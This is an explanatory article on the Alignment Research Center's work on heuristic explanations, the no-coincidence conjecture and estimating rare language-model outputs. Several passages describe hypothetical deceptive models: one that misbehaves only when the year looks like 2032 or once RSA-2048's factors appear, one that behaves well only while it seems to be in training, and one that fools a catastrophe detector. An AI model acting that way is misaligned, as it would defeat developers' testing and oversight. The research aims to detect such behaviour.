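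A much more natural way to combine them is to start with the crude estimate, multiply it by a factor that corrects for ignoring the rows, and then by another that corrects for ignoring the columns. The result is the row estimate times the column estimate, divided by the crude one. For the grid of 1, 2, 3 and 4 it gives 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08, which is closer to the true 10 than any of the three. It is never negative when the entries aren't. But its average error over random grids of 0s and 1s is not zero, so it fails the test of accuracy. That test is a poor guide to good reasoning, because it excludes this estimate and might admit the constant.

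Christiano and colleagues thought the choice of D might be an even greater weakness. Someone who wants to know how often two particular gates are both true is asking about one circuit, but whether an estimator's errors average out depends on which other circuits are included. The researchers rejected accuracy for these reasons. They still believed that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but they had no formal version of this principle that satisfied them.

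### Counting surprise

By then ARC had also proposed a way to score explanations. A score would help people avoid arguments selected to mislead, a problem that consistency rules don't address. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024) measures how surprising a fact remains given the explanation, and adds a penalty for the explanation itself. The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss.

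Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact, given the explanation

The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. It looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as correctly guessing 256 coin tosses, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

One could first point out that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" on three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could as easily have been an AND gate. Each "true" then carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.42 bits of surprise, for a total of 106.25 bits across all 256.

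The circuit also has two halves with the same layout, and a fixed scheme determines, at each of 15 pairs of corresponding places, whether exactly one half has a NOT gate or the two halves match. Noting this takes 15 more bits and shows that the halves tend to give opposite answers, which raises the chance of a "true" output to about 78 per cent. The gain is barely enough to justify the extra bits. However, each of the seven AND and OR gates in the top half corresponds to a gate of the other kind in the bottom half. Noting this takes another 7 bits and shows that the two halves always give opposite answers. One of them must be "true", so the final OR gate always outputs "true" and no surprise remains.

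| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise that remains (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The circuit's designer had chosen the top half at random and derived the bottom half from it, so there was no further pattern to find. ARC concludes more generally that if the total surprise matches the amount of selection used to produce a behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Under the same score, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of the answers of a network that has memorised facts, unless another explanation has a lower total.

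Only the last explanation in the table is a proof, but the second and third still earn credit for what they reveal. ARC wanted to give partial credit because a proof about a network has to allow for the worst possible interaction between its parts, even parts irrelevant to the behaviour. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had written proofs of how accurate a small language-model-style network was at an algorithmic task. The shorter the proof, the further its guaranteed accuracy fell below the true accuracy. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network that approximated the difficult interactions, and its estimates were much closer. This is encouraging, but the network was small enough to test on every possible input, which gives its accuracy without an estimate.

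ARC hoped to find explanations automatically by starting with a general template and adjusting its parameters to reduce the total surprise, much as training adjusts a network's weights. But the total depends on what else the circuit might have contained. Noting that the last gate is OR adds 1 bit if the only alternative is AND, and 2 bits if there were four equally likely kinds of gate. Choosing the set of alternatives is easy for a circuit deliberately built from two kinds of gate, but hard for the weights of a trained network, where the difficulty is much the same as in choosing D.

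Surprise accounting also needs an estimator to produce a score. The 78 per cent in the third row comes from presuming that the AND and OR gates are unrelated, which was the best guess until someone pointed out their pattern. Once G exists, the score can be used to compare two explanations, but it doesn't determine how G should turn an explanation into a probability.

### Whether one estimator can do both jobs

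A more basic doubt is whether proofs and statistical guesses belong in one system. G has to check logic in order to respect proofs, and the presumption of independence also makes it a statistical model. Independence is a good first guess in both number theory and epidemiology, but this may only show that simple assumptions often work. It doesn't follow that a single theory of reasoning covers both logic and statistics.

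A circuit can behave in a surprising way by chance or because of a theorem. Suppose a circuit outputs 0 for every input. Its output may depend on only three of the inputs, which leaves eight cases, and a random circuit of this kind would output 0 in all eight one time in 256. Or the circuit may test whether its inputs solve a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, in which case it always outputs 0 because a theorem rules out any solution. A single circuit can contain parts of both kinds, so explaining every such regularity requires a language that can express a theorem about one part and a statistical guess about another.

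This answer relies on the no-coincidence principle, which ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If surprising regularities often have no explanation, there is less need for a common language. Even if the principle holds, it gives a reason to look for an estimator that handles both kinds of argument but doesn't show that a fast one exists.

### No test for a good enough estimator

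During 2024 ARC moved most of its effort from rules to activation modelling, which means building a statistical description of the numbers a network computes in each layer. A simple version would fit a bell curve to each layer in turn, but Christiano and colleagues expected to need something much richer. They wanted to train the description to be consistent from one layer to the next and to account for the behaviour in question. Christiano left that year, but the paper gives technical reasons for the change. He and his colleagues had tried several versions of the missing rule, and none had worked.

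The most serious gap was that ARC had no test for when an estimator was good enough. Consistency rules constrain how estimates fit together, but an estimator can satisfy them and still be far from the truth, as G is when it estimates 1/16 for the two gates. Surprise accounting comes closer to a test, but it applies only to explanations, and only after someone has decided how to count the surprise. Researchers could not use either to choose between two candidate algorithms, or to judge whether either algorithm was more useful than running the network on random inputs. ARC later adopted comparison with random sampling as its standard.

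## The claim that every surprising regularity has an explanation

ARC's heuristic estimator, G, needs arguments as input. If a trained network's behaviour had no explanation, no argument π could account for it, and even a perfect G would be of no use. ARC believes that any sufficiently surprising behaviour has an explanation, an idea it took from pure mathematics.

### Why mathematicians trust unproved statements

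Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks why mathematicians are so sure of some things that nobody has proved. They are confident, for example, that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in it as often as in a random sequence. Yet nobody has even ruled out that all its digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. Gowers argues that if π favoured some digits there would have to be a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would have produced a noticeable pattern within the first million digits. Computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits when he wrote, with no sign of a pattern.

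This argument starts with Gowers's no-coincidence principle, that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is about 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925. An arbitrary number has roughly a one in a trillion chance of falling so close to a whole number. Advanced number theory explains the coincidence by showing that the number is the sum of 640,320³, 744 and some tiny further terms. Gowers concludes that when mathematicians call a statement probably true, they are judging whether a reason against it is likely to exist.

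A statement can be true for a reason that is not a proof. Freeman Dyson's example, which he gave to the online magazine Edge, is that reversing the digits of a power of two never produces a power of five. The digits of large powers of two look random, so a match would be an enormous coincidence. Dyson believed that the statement was true and that nobody could prove it.

The evidence for the principle is that mathematicians keep finding reasons for apparent flukes. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger describes it in *Opinion 90* as an unproved and unprovable belief that most of his colleagues take for granted. Gowers limits it to "natural" statements, roughly those that need no arbitrary constants. A trained network is full of arbitrary-looking constants, so ARC needed a version of the principle that did not depend on what mathematicians find natural.

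### The computational conjecture

Neyman published that version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, in February 2025. ARC had formulated it in 2023, under Christiano, and had not worked on it directly for a while before publication.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which can be run backwards because every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Each circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

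Suppose n is 20. About a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each has about a one in a million chance (2⁻²⁰) of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so there should be about a million such outputs. If we presume these outcomes are independent, the chance that there are none is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 20 is one in a number with about 455,000 digits.

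ARC suggests making random circuits from n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits and is chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible possibilities. For n = 20, the number of such circuits has fewer than 70,000 digits, so one would not expect any of them to have property P by chance. Some do have it for a plain reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

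According to the conjecture, there is always a reason that someone could write down and a computer could check. More exactly, there exists a verifier V, an algorithm that receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C with property P, there is some π, of a length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

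"Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size, such as its square or cube. Going through all the relevant inputs takes exponential time. ARC suspects that the advice never needs to be much longer than a description of the circuit. Like G, V would read heuristic arguments, but it would only accept or reject them instead of returning an estimate.

ARC tried easier settings first. In one, the coincidence was a random graph with far more triangles than expected, and the principle was true for an uninteresting reason. In another, it was an ordinary circuit that outputs 1 for every input. But many natural kinds of deep random circuit give the same output for every input, so this is hardly a coincidence. V could also have recognized these circuits without an explanation, by running them on a few random inputs. Reversible circuits avoid the first problem because random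 ones seem to scramble their inputs well. Property P avoids the second because, for large n, a few random inputs would almost never produce an output ending in n zeros.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

V must accept every circuit with property P, but it may also accept some without it. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Of the possible settings of those 2n bits, 2ⁿ end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. The expected number of such outputs is one, and the chance of none is about 1/e, so about 37 per cent of these circuits have property P by luck, and V must accept them. The only feature an explanation could cite is that the first n bits stay the same, which is equally true of the other 63 per cent, so V will probably accept those as well. The conjecture allows this because very few random circuits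 have this structure.

A proof checker cannot make mistakes of this kind. If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short, quickly checkable certificate, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. Whether a circuit has property P is a question in coNP, because a single input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros proves that the answer is no. It is also as hard as any question in coNP, because one can turn any ordinary circuit that answers yes or no into a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone on a yes and flips them on a no. The new circuit has property P exactly when the original never answers yes.

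ARC also thinks that NP and coNP are different, so it considers the remaining 1 per cent very important. Almost all long random strings contain nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but a few do not. Similarly, a few random circuits have an odd mixture of gates, and V could flag these as possibly structured without finding out whether they have property P. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post by a reader, shows that under an extra assumption one could raise the 99 per cent as close to 100 as one liked, though V might become exponentially slower. ARC found this stronger version plausible too. The reader who wrote the post leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, and ARC says many theoretical computer scientists do too.

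The conjecture will be hard to prove or refute. It is true if NP = coNP, so refuting it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP, a long-open problem in computer science. If the conjecture is true, ARC expects that the standard axioms of mathematics are probably too weak to prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. Presenting a family of circuits would not refute it, since a proof that they all have property P could itself serve as the advice. Neyman replied that a refutation could still show that every V fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

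Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture by December 2026. An OpenAI model found a counterexample for ARC that year, but to a different conjecture. The most direct evidence comes from small reversible circuits that ARC picked at random from those with property P. Neyman reports that the structure responsible for the property was obvious at a glance, but the dispute is about whether this remains true of large circuits.

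### Random networks in place of random circuits

ARC cares about circuits because it regards a trained network as a coincidence of the same kind, in that it predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would. ARC says that if the conjecture turned out to be false, it might stop believing that networks are explainable and change direction. But reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks that could replace them. The calculation for property P multiplies one probability for each input, so it works only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, which is not the case in many random networks.

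Whether they are depends on the activation function σ, the fixed non-linear function in each layer. Take two inputs to a very wide MLP with random weights, and let k be the correlation between the values they produce in one layer. The correlation in the next layer is then

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²]

where E is the average over numbers z from a standard bell curve, and a₀, a₁ and so on are coefficients that describe the shape of σ. The first of them, a₀, is just the average value of σ(z). If it is zero, uncorrelated values stay uncorrelated, and any other correlation strictly between −1 and 1 moves towards zero from layer to layer. If it is not zero, even unrelated inputs become positively correlated.

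ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so it fails. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61 in the next layer and keeps rising towards 1, until the network gives nearly the same output for every input. Subtracting the average fixes this, and a correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43. GeLU, a smoother relative of ReLU, also fails and can be fixed in the same way. The S-shaped function tanh passes unchanged because its positive and negative values cancel out.

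Dunbar and Aaronson prove that correlations shrink exponentially with depth if the activation function σ is non-linear and has an average of zero, and that otherwise they do not vanish. They assume that the inputs all have the same length, that none is a multiple of another, and that the weights are scaled to keep the values in each layer about the same size. The proof also uses an approximation that neglects some small effects of finite width. For most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with the depth. The remaining dependence between outputs therefore shrinks only as a power of the network's size, while in random reversible circuits it shrinks exponentially.

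Dunbar and Aaronson then state a conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each −1 or 1, and n outputs. The unlikely property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but its numbers seem to need adjusting. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving n negative outputs. If the outputs are independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have the property by chance, and no verifier can accept all of those while rejecting 99 per cent of random networks. The property would again be extremely unlikely if it were that no input makes at least half of the outputs negative. The theorem about correlations does not depend on this detail.

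### Flukes, hidden reasons and brute facts

One reader of ARC's post objected that mathematicians see reasons everywhere because they study only the problems that have them, while most true statements have none. For example, an arbitrary program of 15,000 bits might still be running after 15,000 steps and never stop, and there may be no explanation beyond the fact that it never stops. Hilton answered by counting how much choice went into the statement. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true without needing a reason. ARC expects a reason only when someone has used n bits of choice to find a coincidence much less likely than one in 2ⁿ. Property P passes this test easily once n is large.

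The same reader also appealed to Gödel's work on the limits of proof, arguing that some true statements in any formal system have only absurdly long proofs and that a system of heuristic arguments should have similar gaps. ARC replied that V only has to distinguish circuits that might have property P from random ones, not establish that a circuit has P. This shows that long proofs do not directly threaten the conjecture, but it gives no positive reason to think that a short heuristic argument exists in every case, and the reader was not persuaded.

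Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC and left unconvinced, came to accept the principle after a conversation with Aaronson. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), he still maintains that the principle's most ambitious forms must fail, partly because of Gödel and partly because of cryptography. Someone can build a circuit that behaves surprisingly for a reason that nobody can discover without a secret key. Reversible circuits may lend themselves to this. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explored hiding how a circuit works by making small random changes to a reversible version of it that preserve its behaviour. But the conjecture requires only that suitable advice exists, and that advice could include the secret key. Cryptography is a greater threat to ARC's further hope of finding explanations efficiently.

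Matolcsi was most worried by the objection that some regularities in a network have no explanation inside it. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American political history, so an explanation confined to the network has to treat the pattern as a brute fact about the training data. Once ARC accepts brute facts, it needs a way to limit them. Otherwise "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" could also count as one, and ARC would not notice a model that was only pretending to behave well.

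In 2025 ARC was prepared to accept even some logical facts as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. In a 2026 reply, apparently by Christiano, ARC says that it now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. On this view, it should be possible to work out from a chess model's weights how much losing its queen hurts its chances, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would accept brute facts only where data comes from an unknown source, and would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. One simple fact of this kind is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well would be a poor choice of brute fact, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but ARC has not yet tested it on a network trained on real data.

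An explanation's length also matters less than how long it takes to use. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Winer discusses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so the network has a very short description. But extracting anything from that description requires repeating the whole training run. Winer guesses that good advice would be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

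In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano called it "very likely to be true" that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but thought it less than 50% likely that finding them for neural networks is practical. Winer admitted that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case in which structure makes an estimate fail and advice corrects it. He wrote that good examples in simple models of computation would help greatly, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

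## Estimating the probability of very rare outputs

ARC tested its ideas on language models before it had a theory of explanations. Hilton wanted some of ARC's research not to depend on the exact form of an explanation, and gave low probability estimation as an example. A rare output has a true probability, so researchers can compare methods by their errors without first agreeing on what an explanation is.

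Gabriel Wu and Hilton ran the first such test in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The paper was ARC's first empirical one and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Christiano contributed to the research before he left, according to ARC's post about the paper, *Low probability estimation in language models*. Wu and Hilton finished the work without him.

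### Behaviour that testing would miss

In *Low Probability Estimation*, an October 2025 talk, Hilton described a model that looks for clues about the current year. It behaves well unless the year seems to be 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed it, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. The usual remedy, adversarial training, is to search for inputs that set off the bad behaviour and train the model on them, so it works only if someone finds such an input. For this reason, ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a model that behaves well only while it seems to be in training as a particularly dangerous case.

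Estimating the probability of the bad behaviour might be easier than finding an input that causes it. Nobody would have to write a convincing newspaper from 2032, because one could randomise details such as the president's name so that a tiny fraction of the articles happen to look right. Suppose three neurons each check a different clue, and the bad behaviour starts only if all three are active. An estimator that reads the network's structure could detect this and estimate how often all three are active together, even if nobody has an input that activates them all.

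Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. If the estimate comes from examples of the bad behaviour, this is much the same as adversarial training. Estimating from the network's internal workings instead would give developers a new way to remove behaviour that nobody has managed to trigger.

### A harmless stand-in for catastrophe

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, as a candidate for the next one. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so chance entered only through the input. They chose a target token t, such as "tree", to play the part of the catastrophe, and tried to estimate

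Pr[M(x) = t]

where x is an input drawn at random from a specified distribution and M(x) is the token the model outputs.

Wu and Hilton used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, English words, Spanish text and someone screaming in capital letters. One distribution consisted of phrases such as "A for American R for Return", with initials that spelled ARCTHEORY. The random tokens were independent of one another, so most inputs were nonsense. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and stopped changing them before testing on the other four, which gave similar results.

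To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs per target, too few for even the most likely target to appear once on average. The estimates of the true probabilities are rough for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

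Mean squared error is a poor measure for such small numbers. For a one-in-a-billion token, always answering 0 would give a smaller squared error than 65,536 random runs. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4 and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, however rare the token is. Because an estimate of 0 would make the loss infinite, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula whose three constants they fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens.

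### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when the last word is "oak", which happens in one input in a million. One could end half of the inputs with "oak" instead. Half of the runs would then output "tree", but each would count for only 1/500,000, because "oak" is now 500,000 times as common as before. The average is 1/2 × 1/500,000, or one in a million, which is correct. In general,

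Pr[M(x) = t] = E[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1(M(x) = t) ]

where p(x) is the original probability of input x, q(x) is its new probability, and E is the average over inputs drawn from the new distribution. The last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 if it does not.

Choosing q well is hard. If q concentrates on only a few of the inputs that produce the target, sampling will usually miss the others, and any it does draw may get an enormous weight. Both of Wu and Hilton's versions are guided by gradients, which indicate how the target's logit would change if one token in the input changed.

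Independent token gradient importance sampling scores each possible token at each position by how much that token tends to raise the target's logit. It then makes high-scoring tokens more common, draws a new batch of inputs, updates the scores and repeats. Because it draws each token independently, it can miss an output that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

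Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling can find such combinations. It takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that favours a high logit for the target. Wu and Hilton adapted its way of proposing changes from a technique for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training.

Neither version works if the search never finds an input that produces the target. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, finding such an input is infeasible, but the presumption of independence immediately gives the probability.

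### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and fits a probability distribution to the model's logits or its activations, the numbers it computes internally. It then calculates how often this distribution would produce the target output, so it does not need an example of that output. The simplest version, Gaussian logit difference, fits a bell curve to the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit, then estimates how often the gap would be zero.

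Hilton recalled that the team had tried fitting a bell curve to the logits more generally, but it described their extremes badly, and rare outputs depend on the extremes. The useful part of the attempt was splitting the activations into two pieces. This became quadratic logit decomposition, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the 512 activations from which it calculates the logits each time.
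2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.
3. Find the smallest departure from the average that would make the model output the target, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded set of activations into a, the part along this direction, and b, everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of the n² combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

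The last step assumes that a and b are independent. In Hilton's illustration, color and shape can be recombined, so a red triangle and a blue circle also yield a red circle and a blue triangle. The method gets about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 inputs, and sorting the values of a avoids checking each combination individually.

The gain depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the output. If both follow bell curves and contribute equally, the method needs roughly 32,000 inputs to detect a one-in-a-billion output. If b contributes twice as much as a, it needs about 100,000. If only a contributes, the method has no advantage over ordinary sampling and needs about a billion.

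### Importance sampling came out ahead

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions (lower is better). Ordinary sampling almost always returns 0 for such rare tokens, so in its place Wu and Hilton used the best single constant estimate for all the tokens.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling (best constant) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
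| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent token gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat both kinds of activation extrapolation at every model size. Gaussian logit difference was barely better than a constant estimate. The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition did best in only one of the 24 pairings of model and distribution, Spanish text on the one-layer model. On the ARCTHEORY phrases for the four-layer model, its loss was 2.39, compared with 2.50 for a constant estimate and 0.55 for the random walk.

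Importance sampling might have had a larger lead with more advanced sampling methods from earlier research, which ARC did not try because it was more interested in activation extrapolation. However, importance sampling needed new runs for each target, while quadratic logit decomposition used the same 65,536 runs for every target in a distribution.

Quadratic logit decomposition improved with many more inputs but levelled off while still behind importance sampling, so more computing time would not have closed the gap. Wu and Hilton concluded that the presumption of independence caused the error. It causes the same error when G estimates 1/16 for two gates that share an input, but there an argument can correct the estimate, and here nobody had one. The method was a weak test of heuristic estimators because it used only the last layer, ignoring most of the structure that an explanation would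 describe. Matolcsi, who contributed to the theory behind the paper, still called the result negative for ARC's approach, though not conclusive.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same models. They objected to adjusting the estimates before scoring, because this requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly 0 for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided this but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

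Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that searches among activations instead of inputs. It starts with a set of plausible activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. Nine rounds that each keep a tenth would give an estimate of one in a billion. On a score that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. These results make activation-based methods look more promising than they did in the 2024 paper, but the new method is still a form of sampling rather than a deduction from the network's weights.

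A single token is also a poor model of a catastrophe, since developers could block it. Wu and Hilton were more concerned about long outputs and actions in the world, and pointed out that a formal definition can cover more than it seems to. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code has bugs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, have since studied how often a model gives a harmful answer when asked the same question many times. They too use importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model steered towards harm.

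### Back to simpler networks

By October 2025, ARC had moved on from trained language models. Hilton said in his talk that sampling methods still performed better, but that he expected methods that use a network's structure to eventually outperform them, for theoretical reasons such as the difficulty of reversing SHA-256. Such a method has to find and use all the structure that training puts into a network, so the team turned to small MLPs with random weights, which have no such structure, and planned to add it gradually.

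One of ARC's first problems was to estimate the chance that every output of a single ReLU layer is above zero when the inputs are drawn from a bell curve. If the outputs were independent, this chance would halve with each added output and reach about one in a billion with 30. ARC's algorithm goes through the outputs one at a time, maintaining a polynomial approximation of the probability distribution. The team proved that the algorithm's accuracy improves with computing time at least as fast as sampling's does, and in tests it improved slightly faster. Hilton warned that the comparison treated one term of the polynomial as equal to one random sample, although a term takes more computation.

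He also expected an algorithm for random networks with several layers, which ARC published in 2026 together with results on rare events. ARC's broader hope was the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that with a suitable explanation, reasoning from structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown this for realistic transformers. When an audience member said that real threats would involve long and complex interactions, he agreed that handling them sounded "scarily ambitious". ARC could solve problems on random networks, but those networks lacked the structure that had made the language models difficult.

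### Would better estimates make AI safer?

Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubted that low probability estimation would be useful even if the methods improved. One of his objections was that the probability of a rare output can depend on correlations in the inputs a model receives in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sample prompts. Presuming independence gives (2/10,000)³, or eight in a trillion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue, which could make the real figure far higher. That correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so it need not appear anywhere in the network.

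ARC answered that the estimator needs to capture such correlations only as well as the model does. Matolcsi found this reasonable but thought it left the estimates with little practical use, since a model probably can't predict how often it will misbehave by accident.

Developers could instead use the estimate only as a number to reduce in training. An attacker would look for input distributions with a high estimated risk, and the model would be trained to lower that estimate. Matolcsi thought simple versions of this were worth trying, but saw problems with ARC's ambitious version. It is hard to describe a distribution in which every input looks realistic, and training may lower the estimate by exploiting its errors instead of making the model safer.

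A model could also wait for a signal that nobody can produce in advance. In one of Christiano's examples, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to have factorised yet. The factors are easy to check once found, but they have almost no chance of appearing in any distribution that developers write beforehand, so the estimated risk would be too small to affect training. Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids this problem.

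Matolcsi's greatest worry was that good estimates may be impossible. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". It could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi could not see how anyone would add up their probabilities. ARC again answered that it needed to know the probability only as well as the model does, but after more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi could not explain what this meant. It might mean extracting a probability that a scheming model considers while it plans. That would be the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and estimating probabilities over many inputs would not obviously help with it.

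In a 2025 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher accepted much of this and listed small estimates being "lost in the noise" among the most serious objections, though Christiano still expected to overcome them all. The researcher mainly wanted a theory of heuristic arguments that works on neural networks and expected it to be useful for something even if the plans for low probability estimation changed. Matolcsi replied that such a theory would still have to deal with brute facts about the world.

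After some thought, the ARC researcher agreed. The only application that might avoid brute facts was estimating the probability of a formally defined event over a formally defined distribution, the kind of problem Wu and Hilton had tested. ARC did not find this application especially compelling, partly because the model would still have learned from real data.

The Alignment Research Center wrote in June 2026 that much of what it then considered central came after Matolcsi's posts. The 2026 reply, apparently by Christiano, sets a clearer standard for purely computational systems, since outsiders can check whether an estimate beats running the system. However, it says that a very specific question may need extra advice, roughly as long as the question itself, and it does not solve the RSA-2048 example.

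## Matching the accuracy of random sampling

ARC first hoped to beat random sampling on rare outputs. In November 2025 it made sampling the benchmark for all its mechanistic estimates, which an algorithm deduces from the structure of a computation. ARC now counts such an estimate as good enough if it is at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. Unlike the consistency rules of 2024, this standard lets researchers compare any two algorithms, by experiment or by proof.

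ARC still uses surprise accounting to judge whether it fully understands a network. In *AlgZoo*, a post about very small trained networks, ARC describes matching sampling as generally an easier goal than full understanding, and more relevant for rare events. Even so, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on one of these networks, which has only 432 weights.

### Three conditions, each one in a million

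The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* starts from a plan to train a model against an attacker who looks for risky distributions of inputs. It adds a catastrophe detector C, perhaps built from several language models that investigate together, which returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The plan requires estimating how often C returns 1, even when that is extremely rare.

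The plan has another weakness, since a model smarter than C might fool it. ARC hopes to deal with that through mechanistic anomaly detection.

Suppose someone examines C and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions are all true of the model's output. They also find, from the structure of the model and its inputs, that the conditions are independent. If each is true one time in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about a million runs, or 3 million in total, and perhaps fewer if the conditions have structure of their own. A million runs would catch each condition only about once, so a reliable estimate would need more, but even a hundred times as many runs would be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

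The saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. As with Matolcsi's unkind prompts, a hidden correlation could make the true probability far higher, and measuring each condition separately would not reveal it. A standard for such estimates therefore has to cover both the explanation and the algorithm that uses it.

### The matching sampling principle

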